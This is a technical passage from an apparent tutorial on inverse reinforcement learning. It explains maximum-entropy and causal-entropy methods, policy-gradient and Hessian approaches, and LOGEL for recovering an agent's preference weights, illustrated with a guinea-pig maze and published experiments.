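Suppose for now that the environment is deterministic, trajectories have a fixed length, and there is no discounting. Let $\mathbf{g}(\tau)$ be the totals along trajectory $\tau$, and let $\mathbf{V}^E$ be the demonstrator's average totals. Entropy measures how uncommitted a distribution is. It is zero when one trajectory is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The problem is

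$$\max_P \; -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\mathbf{g}(\tau) = \mathbf{V}^E, \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1.$$

Lagrange's method attaches a multiplier to each constraint: $\theta_i$ for the total on objective $i$, and $\mu$ for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{g}(\tau) + \mu = 0,$$

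and therefore

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{g}(\tau)}}{Z(\boldsymbol{\theta})}, \qquad Z(\boldsymbol{\theta}) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{g}(\tau')}.$$

The maximum-entropy distribution applies the exponential rule for noisy choice to whole trajectories, with the Lagrange multipliers as the weights. The derivation does not assume that the demonstrator has weights.

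To find $\boldsymbol{\theta}$, the analyst maximizes the average log-probability of the observed trajectories,

$$L(\boldsymbol{\theta}) = \boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{V}^E - \log Z(\boldsymbol{\theta}).$$

Differentiating $\log Z$ gives $\sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\mathbf{g}(\tau)$, the totals that the model expects. Writing these as $\mathbf{V}^{\boldsymbol{\theta}}$, the gradient is

$$\nabla L = \mathbf{V}^E - \mathbf{V}^{\boldsymbol{\theta}}.$$

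If the demonstrator collects more hay than the model predicts, the hay entry of $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ goes up. Differentiating again gives minus the covariance of the totals, so any local maximum of $L$ is also a global maximum. This depends on the score being linear in $\boldsymbol{\theta}$, as *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out before replacing the weighted sum with a distance.

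Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm uses a similar difference in totals, but treats the latest difference as the weights. Here $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ accumulates the differences and stops changing once the difference is zero. In the maze, $\boldsymbol{\theta} = (0, 0)$ predicts each location on a quarter of runs, for an average meal of (0.575, 0.5). If the animal's average is (0.7, 0.4), the first gradient is (0.125, −0.1), so the first step makes the carrot entry negative, but later steps bring it back above zero.

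### Summing over every trajectory

The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. An agent with four moves has about $10^{12}$ possible trajectories of 20 steps. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards, much as value iteration does. In the present notation, one round of fitting goes as follows:

1. Set $V(s) = 0$ at the end of the trajectory.
2. Work back one step at a time. For each action, compute $Q(s,a) = \boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{r}(s,a) + V(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state, and then $V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$.
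3. Set the action probabilities to $\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$.
4. Work forwards from the starting state, using these probabilities to find how often the model visits each state at each step.
5. Multiply the visits by the action probabilities and reward vectors, and add them up to get $\mathbf{V}^{\boldsymbol{\theta}}$.
6. Add a small multiple of $\mathbf{V}^E - \mathbf{V}^{\boldsymbol{\theta}}$ to $\boldsymbol{\theta}$, and repeat.

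The values depend on the time step as well as the state. The calculation is exact because $e^{V(s)}$ is the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over every way of continuing from $s$, and at the start this sum is $Z$. A 20-step problem on a five-by-five grid needs about 2,000 action values. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) handle discounting by multiplying $V(s')$ by $\gamma$ and discounting the entropy too.

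In the version of the maze with a fork, the left tunnel leads to locations 1 and 2 and the right tunnel to locations 3 and 4. With $\boldsymbol{\theta} = (5, 5)$, the locations score 5, 5, 6 and 5.5. The left tunnel's soft value is $\log(e^5 + e^5) = 5.69$ and the right tunnel's is $\log(e^6 + e^{5.5}) = 6.47$, so the animal turns right on 69% of runs. It reaches location 3 on 43% of runs, exactly as it would without the fork. In the action-level Boltzmann model, each tunnel's value is the score of its best location. That model predicts a right turn on 73% of runs and location 3 on 46%, so its predictions depend on where the maze forks.

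Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn. The path model assigns each route a probability of one third, while the action-level model assigns 50% to the route with a different first turn and 25% to each of the other two.

The path model has a similar weakness. If the experimenter adds a second door to location 1, the model counts two trajectories there instead of one, and for $\boldsymbol{\theta} = (5, 5)$ the location's share rises from 16% to 27%. The extra door would probably not affect a real guinea pig's choice.

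### When chance affects the outcome

In a random environment, a trajectory depends on luck as well as choice. The 2008 paper assumes that the randomness has little effect on behaviour and multiplies $e^{\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{g}(\tau)}$ by the probabilities of the transitions. In the backward pass, the value of an action then includes

$$\log \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{V(s')} \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

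The first expression gives too much weight to lucky outcomes. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, interpret it as describing an agent that can choose the next state, with a penalty equal to the log of that state's probability.

Suppose Chester, who likes only hay, has $\beta = 10$, so that $\boldsymbol{\theta} = (10, 0)$. One tunnel leads to location 3, and the other has a trapdoor that drops him at location 1 or location 2 with equal probability. Location 3 scores 6, and the trapdoor scores 10 or 0, for an average of 5. A noisy animal that understands the odds would take the trapdoor on 27% of runs. The 2008 formula gives the trapdoor a value of 9.3 and predicts that it is taken on 96% of runs.

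The error also affects the weights. If Chester takes the trapdoor on 27% of runs, the only $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ that matches his totals under the 2008 formula is (5, 5). He lands on the carrot as often as on the hay, and the formula treats each landing as partly his choice, so he appears to like the two foods equally.

The correction is to count only the uncertainty in the agent's own choices. The causal entropy of a policy is

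$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where each choice depends only on what the agent knows at the time. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of whole trajectories is this quantity plus the entropy of the transitions. Maximizing the whole-trajectory entropy therefore favours actions with uncertain results. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) likewise describes the correction as removing a bonus that comes from the environment's own randomness.

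Maximizing causal entropy subject to the same totals gives the same algorithm, except that step 2 uses the ordinary average over next states. Location 3 has 0.1 more of each food than the trapdoor's average, so the corrected model fits Chester's behaviour with any $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ whose entries sum to 10, including the true one. In a deterministic environment, the two versions agree.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on simulated pursuit games with three agents in a four-by-four grid, where moves could fail. The corrected model consistently predicted the agents' actions better. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later derived the 2008 formula for random environments without the approximation. The formula is therefore a valid statistical model, but the agent it describes is still too willing to take risks.

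### Weights and noise in one vector

The fitted vector $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ is the product $\beta\mathbf{w}$. If all its entries are positive, their sum gives the rationality parameter $\beta$, and dividing $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ by that sum gives the weights $\mathbf{w}$.

The table shows the fits for three animals. The animal that always goes to location 3 appears twice, for a reason explained below.

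| Observed behaviour | Fitted $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ | Hay weight | $\beta$ | Predicted % of visits to locations 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 16, 42 and 26 visits in 100 runs | (4.8, 4.8) | 0.50 | 9.6 | 16, 16, 42, 26 |
| Always location 4 | (5.27, 3.89) | 0.58 | 9.2 | 29, 7, 36, 28 |
| Always location 3, tolerance 0.05 | (3.4, 3.8) | 0.47 | 7.1 | 15, 23, 38, 25 |
| Always location 3, tolerance 0.01 | (18.2, 19.7) | 0.48 | 38 | 1, 4, 85, 10 |

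For the first animal, the model reproduces both the visits and the average meal. For the animal that insists on 0.7 hay and always goes to location 4, the fit is the same as under the action-level Boltzmann model, because the animal makes only one choice in the maze. The model reproduces this animal's average meal of (0.7, 0.4) exactly, but predicts location 4 on only 28% of runs and location 3 more often.

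The calculation uses only the average meal, so it gives the same $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ for an animal that gets the same average by mixing locations 1, 2 and 3 and never visits location 4. Matched totals are no evidence that the model is right, because the fit guarantees them for any behaviour whose totals some $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ can reproduce. The analyst has to check something the fit didn't use, such as how often the animal visits each location.

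Ziebart and colleagues prove that, among models that use only the totals, the maximum-entropy model has the smallest worst-case log loss, which is the average of minus the log of the probability given to what actually happens. For an average meal of (0.7, 0.4), its loss is 1.27, both for the animal that always goes to location 4 and for the one that never does. Giving all four locations equal probability would result in a loss of 1.39. The model is therefore a safe way to forecast for someone who knows only the average meal, but it is barely better than guessing.

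No finite $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ exactly fits the animal that always goes to location 3, because any finite $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ gives the other locations some probability and so cannot produce an average of exactly (0.6, 0.6). The likelihood keeps rising as $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ grows, so the fit never converges. Ziebart and colleagues assume that every action has positive probability, and suggest matching the totals only to within a small tolerance when that assumption fails. This amounts to subtracting from $L$ the tolerance times the sum of the absolute values of the components of $\boldsymbol{\theta}$, which is a form of regularization.

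With a tolerance of 0.05 on each food, $\beta$ is 7.1, and with 0.01 it is 38. The size of $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ now depends mainly on the analyst's tolerance, so we can infer little about the animal from it. The hay weight barely changes, but it doesn't measure the animal's tastes either. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, it approaches 0.46, the answer from Ng and Russell's next-best margin rule.

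### Taxi drivers and mechanics

Ziebart and colleagues first applied the method to taxi routes, using GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh that covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They modelled the road network as a deterministic decision process with over 300,000 road segments as states. They described each route by 22 totals, such as miles on each type of road and numbers of left and right turns. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, then used 20% of the rest to fit a single $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ for all the drivers and the other 7,403 trips to test it.

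Given a trip's start and destination, each method predicted the route:

| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-level Boltzmann model | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvement over the action-level model is statistically significant but small. The researchers also converted the weights into seconds, so a turn or a mile of local road can be compared with time on the interstate. The drivers' true trade-offs were unknown, so the experiment tested the predicted routes, not the weights. A single weight vector for all 25 drivers also can't show individual preferences, such as one driver's strong dislike of left turns.

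The 2010 paper has an example closer to preference inference, in which a simulated mechanic tests and replaces parts until a car starts. Each action costs the owner money, earns the mechanic a profit and takes time. Ziebart and colleagues note that an unethical mechanic might favour profit, while an overbooked one might favour speed. The simulated mechanic chose the action with the highest value after Gaussian noise was added, so its errors didn't quite match those the model assumes. The model still predicted its actions better than one based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data. This experiment also tested prediction, and the paper doesn't compare the fitted weights with the true ones.

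### Agents trained with an entropy bonus

For some artificial agents, the maximum-entropy model describes exactly what training rewards. Many reinforcement learning algorithms add an entropy bonus to encourage exploration, so that the agent maximizes

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} + \alpha H(\pi).$$

Dividing the objective by $\alpha$ doesn't change the best policy, and it gives the problem that the backward pass solves with $\boldsymbol{\theta} = \mathbf{w}/\alpha$. An agent that has reached the optimum therefore fits the model exactly, with $\beta = 1/\alpha$. An agent trained in the maze with weights (0.5, 0.5) and $\alpha = 0.1$ would go to location 3 on 43% of runs. If the developer knows $\alpha$, the analyst can check that the entries of the fitted $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ sum to about 10.

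The match can still fail in practice. Training may stop early, or the developer may reduce the bonus during training. Some agents sample their actions during training but always take the most probable one after deployment. The agent above would then go to location 3 every time, and the analyst's estimate of $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ would again grow without limit. Language models are often trained with a penalty for departing from a reference model instead of the plain bonus. This changes the formula and is covered in a later section.

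People have no such training objective. Gleave and Toyer describe the bonus as a way to treat a person's suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so that no demonstration has zero probability. This is useful, but a commuter who takes the same slightly slow road every day isn't making random mistakes, and the model would predict much more variety. Averages can hide this mismatch, as they do for the animal at location 4.

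### How quickly the estimate settles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ is unique and how much data is needed to estimate it. For linear rewards, it is unique if the second derivative of the fitting objective is strictly positive in every direction. This condition fails if the demonstrator can't affect one of the objectives, such as access to water when every location has a water bowl. Regularization would set that objective's entry in $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ to zero, which an analyst could easily misread as indifference to water.

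When $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ is unique, the squared error, weighted by how strongly each direction affects the objective, provably falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ trajectories, so four times as much data halves the unsquared error. In a deterministic environment with a correct model, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. In a random environment, maximum likelihood and matching totals can give different answers on a finite sample, and only matching totals remains a convex problem.

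Average meals determine the direction of $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ much better than its size. If an animal followed the model with $\boldsymbol{\theta} = (5.27, 3.89)$, the standard error from 100 runs would be about 0.02 for its hay weight but about 2.7 for $\beta$, almost a third of $\beta$'s value.

The $1/n$ result holds even for a wrong model, in which case the estimate approaches the $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ that fits best. In the extreme case of the animal that always goes to location 4, the meal never varies, so the first run gives the final estimate, and a standard error based on the observed variation would be zero. Under the fitted model, the hay in a single run has a standard deviation of 0.25. Comparing the observed and predicted spreads is another way to detect a wrong model, and it requires only the totals of individual runs.

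### Convergence without the entropy

Some multi-objective problems have too many solutions for the soft calculation. *A proof of imitation of Wasserstein inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization* (Kitaoka and Eto, 2023) gives the example of a work-shift schedule that balances holiday requests, even workloads and staff training. A solver can find the best schedule for given weights, but summing $e^{\text{score}}$ over every possible schedule takes too much computation.

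Eto's method, Wasserstein inverse reinforcement learning, replaces the model's expected totals with the totals of the best solution:

$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \text{Proj}\Big[\mathbf{w} - \alpha_k\big(\mathbf{V}^{\text{best}}(\mathbf{w}) - \mathbf{V}^E\big)\Big].$$

Here both totals are averages over the observed problems, $\alpha_k$ is the step size in round $k$, and Proj moves the result to the nearest allowed weight vector. Apart from the projection, this is the maximum-entropy update for a demonstrator that never errs. The update reduces average regret, which is convex in the weights. *A proof of convergence of inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization* (Kitaoka, 2023) proves that both this method and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning converge. The companion paper's statement of the result requires step sizes that shrink to zero but add up to infinity.

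Convergence here means that regret approaches its minimum. To determine whether the learner also imitates the expert, Kitaoka and Eto assume that the expert's solutions are exactly optimal for some weights. If average regret over $N$ problems is below $\varepsilon$, the regret on any one problem is below $N\varepsilon$, because regret is never negative. If the difference in average totals reaches exactly zero, and the learner and expert break ties by the same rule, their solutions match in every problem.

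Neither result implies that the learner finds the expert's weights. With an animal that always goes to location 3 and step sizes of 0.1, 0.05, 0.033 and so on, the method stops after four updates at a hay weight of 0.404 if it starts from 0.3, and at 0.596 if it starts from 0.7. Both estimates reproduce the behaviour perfectly, though a true weight of 0.5 would lie halfway between them. An animal that always goes to location 4 violates the assumption that the expert is optimal, and the learner never picks that location.

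### Recovering rewards by classification and regression

The methods above solve a planning problem for every candidate $\boldsymbol{\theta}$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) avoids this with GenPQR, short for generalized policy-to-Q-to-reward. The algorithm estimates the demonstrator's action probabilities and then recovers the reward from them.

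The second step needs an extra assumption. Under the maximum-entropy model, the reward $r(s,a) = \log\pi(a \mid s)$ explains any policy that gives every action some probability. It makes the soft value of every state zero, so the demonstrator has nothing to plan for. Many other rewards explain the same policy equally well. GenPQR therefore requires a normalization: in each state, the analyst must know the average reward under some chosen distribution over actions. The simplest version uses an anchor action $a_0$ whose reward is zero everywhere. The steps are then:

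1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
2. Solve $Q(s,a) = \log\pi(a \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a_0)]$ by repeated regression on the observed transitions.
3. Set $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_0)$.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also starts from an estimated policy, but singles out one reward by a least-squares rule.

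The GenPQR experiments used a simulated environment in which one action, the anchor, was known to have zero reward. They compared GenPQR with an earlier method, DeepPQR, which learns part of its estimate only from steps where the demonstrator took the anchor action. With 200 trajectories and a rare anchor, the mean squared error in the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common anchor, the errors were 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

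GenPQR returns a reward for each state and action, so an analyst who wants weights also needs to regress the recovered rewards on the known reward vectors. Known objectives can also supply the anchor, because an action that yields nothing on any objective has zero reward whatever the weights are. In the maze, this could be staying in the cage, with a reward vector of (0, 0). However, agents rarely choose such an action. An animal with $\boldsymbol{\theta} = (5, 5)$ would stay in its cage about once in 950 runs, so the experimenter would need thousands of runs to estimate the anchor's probability well.

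The final regression lets the analyst check whether any weights fit the behaviour, which matching totals doesn't. Suppose that, for the animal that always goes to location 4, the classifier gives that location a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. The recovered rewards are then equal at locations 1, 2 and 3, and 4.6 higher at location 4. The first three locations can have equal rewards only if the hay and carrot weights are both zero, but then location 4 would have the same reward too. No weights come close to fitting, so the regression errors are large.

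## Reading weights from a policy's gradient

A trained agent's policy is usually a formula with adjustable parameters. If the parameters are at their best setting, no small adjustment can raise the agent's score. An adjustment that gains some hay must then lose some carrot, and the weights can be worked out from how much carrot is lost for each gain in hay. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization* (Pirotta and Restelli, 2016) uses this to recover the weights without solving a planning problem.

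### Gradients that cancel

Let $\boldsymbol{\eta}$ be the policy's parameters. The gradient $\nabla V_i$ lists how fast the expected total on objective $i$ changes as each parameter changes. Placing the gradients side by side gives a matrix $J$, with one column per objective and one row per parameter. At an optimum, the weighted sum of the columns is zero:

$$J\mathbf{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i \nabla V_i = \mathbf{0}.$$

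Estimation errors and imperfect agents usually rule out an exact solution, so the method looks for the weights that come closest:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}} \; \|J\mathbf{w}\|^2 = \mathbf{w}^{\top} G\, \mathbf{w}, \qquad G = J^{\top}J, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The problem is convex and small. With five objectives, $G$ is a five-by-five matrix, even if the policy is a neural network with millions of parameters. When an exact solution exists, the weights lie in the null space of $G$, the set of vectors that $G$ maps to zero, and standard linear algebra finds them directly. Otherwise, the solution is the weight vector that makes the gradient of the weighted objective as small as possible.

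The solution is unique only if the columns of $J$ can cancel in just one way, which requires at least $d-1$ policy parameters. Pirotta and Restelli first remove any objective that the agent cannot affect, because its gradient is zero. If several solutions remain, they choose one with few non-zero weights, which also assumes that the demonstrator cares about only a few objectives.

Suppose a guinea pig goes to location 1 with probability $p$ and to location 3 otherwise, and a single parameter $\eta$ sets $p = 1/(1+e^{-\eta})$. Its average meal is $(0.6 + 0.4p,\; 0.6 - 0.6p)$, and the two gradients are

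$$0.4\,p(1-p) \quad \text{and} \quad -0.6\,p(1-p).$$

The two weighted gradients cancel when the hay weight is 0.6, for any $p$ between 0 and 1. This is the corner weight at which the two locations tie, and an animal that maximizes its score would mix them only in that case. But as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, both gradients shrink to zero and every weight vector fits.

### Estimating the gradients from trajectories

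The analyst can estimate the gradients from the demonstrator's own trajectories, without knowing the transition probabilities. The simplest estimator, REINFORCE, averages over $n$ trajectories:

$$\nabla V_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\tau}\Big(\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)\big(g_i(\tau) - b_i\big).$$

Here $g_i(\tau)$ is the discounted total on objective $i$ along trajectory $\tau$. The term $\nabla \log \pi$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely. The baseline $b_i$ is a constant, such as the average total, that reduces noise without changing the expected result. A related estimator, GPOMDP, credits each reward only to the actions that came before it.

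The baseline greatly affects the recovered weights. If $p$ is 0.27 and the animal happens to visit location 1 on 30 of 100 runs instead of 27, the estimated hay weight without a baseline is 0.52. Subtracting the average meal restores it to 0.6. Pirotta and Restelli saw the same effect in their simplest test problem, where the error after 1,000 trajectories without a baseline was larger than the error after 10 trajectories with one.

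They also prove a bound on the error in the weights, for a demonstrator that is exactly optimal under some weighting. If every estimated gradient is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, then

$$\|\hat{\mathbf{w}} - \mathbf{w}^*\| \le \sqrt{2\Big(1 - \sqrt{1 - (\epsilon/\rho)^2}\Big)},$$

where $\rho$ is the radius of the largest $(d-1)$-dimensional ball that fits inside the convex hull of the estimated gradients. In the two-location example, $\rho$ is about half of $p(1-p)$. With a gradient error of 0.001, the bound is about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.27 and about 0.2 when $p$ is 0.99. When $p$ is 0.999, the error exceeds $\rho$ and the bound says nothing. A consistent demonstrator is therefore the hardest kind to measure this way.

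### Results on a regulator and a mountain car

Pirotta and Restelli mainly tested their method on the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which an agent pushes a system back towards zero and incurs penalties that grow with the square of the deviation and of the effort. The separate penalties are the objectives. The researchers drew 20 random weight vectors for each of several problem sizes, from 2 to 20 dimensions, and gave the method the agent's true policy parameters. With baselines, the error in the weights was small even with few trajectories and fell with more.

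On the five-dimensional problem with 1,000 trajectories, the null-space version took under two seconds, while an iterative version that also handles non-linear rewards took between four minutes and an hour.

An observer of a person or an opponent doesn't have the policy parameters and must first fit a policy to the recorded actions, usually by maximum likelihood. Pirotta and Restelli tried this on a one-dimensional regulator whose best action is proportional to the state. They fitted a straight line, a cubic polynomial and a sum of five bell-shaped curves. The error in the weights fell steadily with the line and the polynomial. With the bell curves, it also fell for REINFORCE and GPOMDP, but not for a third gradient estimator, even with 1,000 trajectories. The shape of the fitted policy matters because the gradients are computed from that policy rather than the demonstrator's real one.

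The mountain-car test is less informative about weights because its reward was a weighted sum of 49 bell-shaped features of position and speed, so the weights had no meaning like "hay" or "carrot". In this task, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The demonstrator chose a random action 10% of the time. The researchers trained a new driver on each recovered reward and counted its steps to the goal. The gradient method did best of five methods when demonstrations were very scarce and ranked in the middle when they were plentiful. The reward it recovered favoured approaching the goal slowly, which added a few steps.

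### Variation that is not indifference

Agents often vary their behaviour for reasons other than indifference. For example, an agent might be trained on weights (0.5, 0.5) with an entropy bonus of $\alpha = 0.1$ and be able to choose only between locations 1 and 3. It prefers location 3 but goes to location 1 on about 27% of runs. The plain gradient method returns a hay weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5, and it returns 0.6 for every other mixture of these two locations too.

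The repair is to include the bonus in the condition for an optimum:

$$J\mathbf{w} + \alpha \nabla H = \mathbf{0}.$$

The gradient of the entropy is $-\eta\, p(1-p)$, and a $p$ of 0.27 corresponds to $\eta = -1$. Dividing by $p(1-p)$ leaves

$$0.4h - 0.6(1-h) + 0.1 = 0,$$

so $h = 0.5$, the true weight. The analyst has to know the bonus for this to work. If it had been 0.2, the same behaviour would imply a hay weight of 0.4.

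If the agent can choose among all four locations, its policy has more free parameters, and the data can determine both the weights and the bonus. Ignoring the bonus then causes a smaller error, giving a hay weight of 0.51. The error is also detectable, because the weighted gradient is still about a fifth as long as either objective's own gradient. With only two locations, the gradients cancel exactly, so the analyst can't detect the error this way.

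A demonstrator that never varies causes the opposite problem. Pirotta and Restelli suggest adding artificial randomness to its policy, for example by giving every action some probability. Suppose an animal always goes to location 1, and an experimenter assigns that location a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. With one parameter per location, the gradient of objective $i$ has the entries $\pi_k (r_{ki} - V_i)$, and minimizing the norm gives a hay weight of 0.54, but this animal's hay weight must be at least 0.6. The same method gives 0.54 for an animal that always goes to location 3 and 0.48 for one that always goes to location 4.

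The estimates are so similar because the method favours weights under which the average score would hardly change if the animal changed its habits. At a hay weight of 0.54, location 3 is clearly better than location 1, but the first animal visits it so rarely that the gradient towards it is tiny. Pirotta and Restelli regard a result as reliable when the remaining gradient is below a threshold that depends on the problem. Here the remaining gradient is only a twentieth of the gradient under pure hay, but the estimate is still wrong.

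### Telling a maximum from a minimum

A zero gradient can also occur at the worst setting of the parameters. Suppose an experimenter gives the animal hay only if it turns left twice in a row, and carrot only if it turns right twice in a row. If it turns left with probability $x$ each time, its average meal is $(x^2, (1-x)^2)$. At $x = 0.3$, the gradients cancel for a hay weight of 0.7. But the animal's score under that weight is 0.21, the lowest for any value of $x$. Always turning left would score 0.7, and always turning right would score 0.3.

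Second derivatives can detect this. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of a total with respect to the policy parameters, and like the gradient it is linear in the weights:

$$H(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_i w_i H_i.$$

If every eigenvalue of $H(\mathbf{w})$ is negative, the score curves downwards in every direction and the policy is a local maximum. A positive eigenvalue means the policy is a minimum or a saddle point, which is a maximum in some directions and a minimum in others. In the left–right example, the second derivative with respect to $x$ is 2 for every weight vector, so the test rejects them all. The mixture of locations 1 and 3 is a borderline case, because at a hay weight of 0.6 every $p$ gives the same score and the second derivative is zero. With the entropy bonus and the true weight of 0.5, the second derivative is about −0.02, which confirms a maximum.

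*Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, uses the Hessian both to discard false solutions and to choose among those that remain. They prefer the reward that penalizes departures from the demonstrator's policy most sharply, and compare this to the margin rules. One version makes the largest eigenvalue as negative as possible, so that the score falls quickly even in the flattest direction. Another minimizes the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, while keeping them all negative. Both optimizations are too slow for most real problems, so the paper also gives a shortcut. It drops any reward feature whose Hessian has eigenvalues of both signs, reverses the sign of any feature for which the policy is a minimum, and weights the remaining features by their traces.

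The shortcut suits the paper's setting, where the algorithm constructs the reward features from the demonstrations. When the objectives are already known, reversing a sign would turn a preference for hay into a dislike of it. The analyst can still use the test for a maximum, but favouring the sharpest maximum adds an assumption about the demonstrator.

Metelli and colleagues also show how little can be learned from a policy when the objectives are unknown. A five-by-five grid with four moves has 100 unknown rewards, one for each state-action pair. Because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, even the most flexible policy gives at most 75 independent equations, which leaves at least 25 degrees of freedom in the rewards.

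Their experiments measure how fast a new agent learns from the recovered reward. In a simulated taxi task with 100 demonstrations, agents learned faster from the recovered reward than from the true one, whether or not the demonstrator made random mistakes. Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2020), in *On the use of the policy gradient and Hessian*, report the same advantage in finite and continuous environments. This faster learning makes the recovered reward useful for training, but the recovered reward evidently differs from the demonstrator's.

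### Watching an agent while it learns

An agent in training is not yet near an optimum, so its gradient should not be zero. But the direction in which its parameters move also carries information about its weights. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that the agent climbs the gradient of its own score:

$$\boldsymbol{\eta}_{t+1} = \boldsymbol{\eta}_t + \lambda_t J_t \mathbf{w},$$

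where $\lambda_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$. Their method, LOGEL, finds the weights that best explain the observed changes $\Delta_t = \boldsymbol{\eta}_{t+1} - \boldsymbol{\eta}_t$ over $m$ updates. This is a least-squares regression, with the solution

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \Big(\sum_{t=1}^{m} \lambda_t^2 J_t^{\top} J_t\Big)^{-1} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \lambda_t J_t^{\top} \Delta_t.$$

For example, two untrained agents might visit locations 1 and 3 equally often, one with Chester's weights, (1, 0), and the other with Louis's, (0.5, 0.5). The stationary method estimates a hay weight of 0.6 for both. But with a learning rate of 1, the next update raises $\eta$ by 0.1 for the agent with Chester's weights and lowers it by 0.025 for the other. An experimenter who knows the learning rate and requires the weights to sum to 1 can calculate each agent's weights exactly from its change in $\eta$.

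Usually the observer has only trajectories from successive stages of training. LOGEL then works in three steps:

1. Fit a policy to the trajectories from each stage by maximum likelihood, and estimate its gradients.
2. Hold the learning rates fixed and compute the weights by least squares.
3. Hold the weights fixed and compute the learning rate that best explains each update, subject to a small positive minimum. Return to step 2 until the values settle.

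If the rates are unknown, doubling them all and halving the weights explains the updates equally well, so only the relative weights can be determined. In the two-location maze, even those cannot be determined, because a fall in $\eta$ shows only that the hay weight is below 0.6. With a separate parameter for each of the four locations, the direction of one update determines the ratio of the hay weight to the carrot weight.

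A learner also visits states that a trained agent avoids. Ramponi and colleagues give the example of a driver learning a new circuit. An observer can learn from the driver's early mistakes which situations the driver then tries to avoid. But a learner improves only a limited number of times, and more updates don't fully compensate for poor gradient estimates. The paper's error bound has a term that shrinks only with more trajectories per stage, although this term did not seem to matter in the experiments.

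The first experiments used a grid with five kinds of terrain, worth −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. The learner followed the gradient, and the observer knew the learner's policy parameters. LOGEL recovered the weights from a single update when the gradients were accurate, but needed several updates with only five short trajectories per stage.

In a harder test, the observer had to estimate the policies of four types of learner. One used plain policy gradients, one used Q-learning, which learns action values, and two used methods that include an entropy term. Rewards from LOGEL led to good policies for all four. An earlier method by Jacq, Geist and colleagues, which assumes that the learner improves its policy in a particular entropy-regularized way, failed on the policy-gradient learner and needed more updates than LOGEL on two of the others.

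Ramponi and colleagues also tested LOGEL on two robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Reacher, an arm that moves to a target, and Hopper, a one-legged jumper. The learners used proximal policy optimization, which does not follow the plain gradient. The observer watched only the second half of the 20 training stages because the early ones were too noisy. LOGEL found a reward that worked for both robots, though a new Reacher learned more slowly from it. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed on Hopper, and a third method, which treats later trajectories as better than earlier ones, failed on Reacher.

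These tests suggest that LOGEL can find a useful reward even when the assumed learning rule is only roughly right. They provide less evidence about the weights, since both the four-learner test and the robot tests scored the resulting policies. The assumption about learning can fail because many training programs rescale the step for each parameter separately, which changes the direction of the update, and because a person may not learn by anything like gradient ascent. An analyst with a developer's saved copies and training code could use the actual update rule in the regression.

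### The same condition for single decisions

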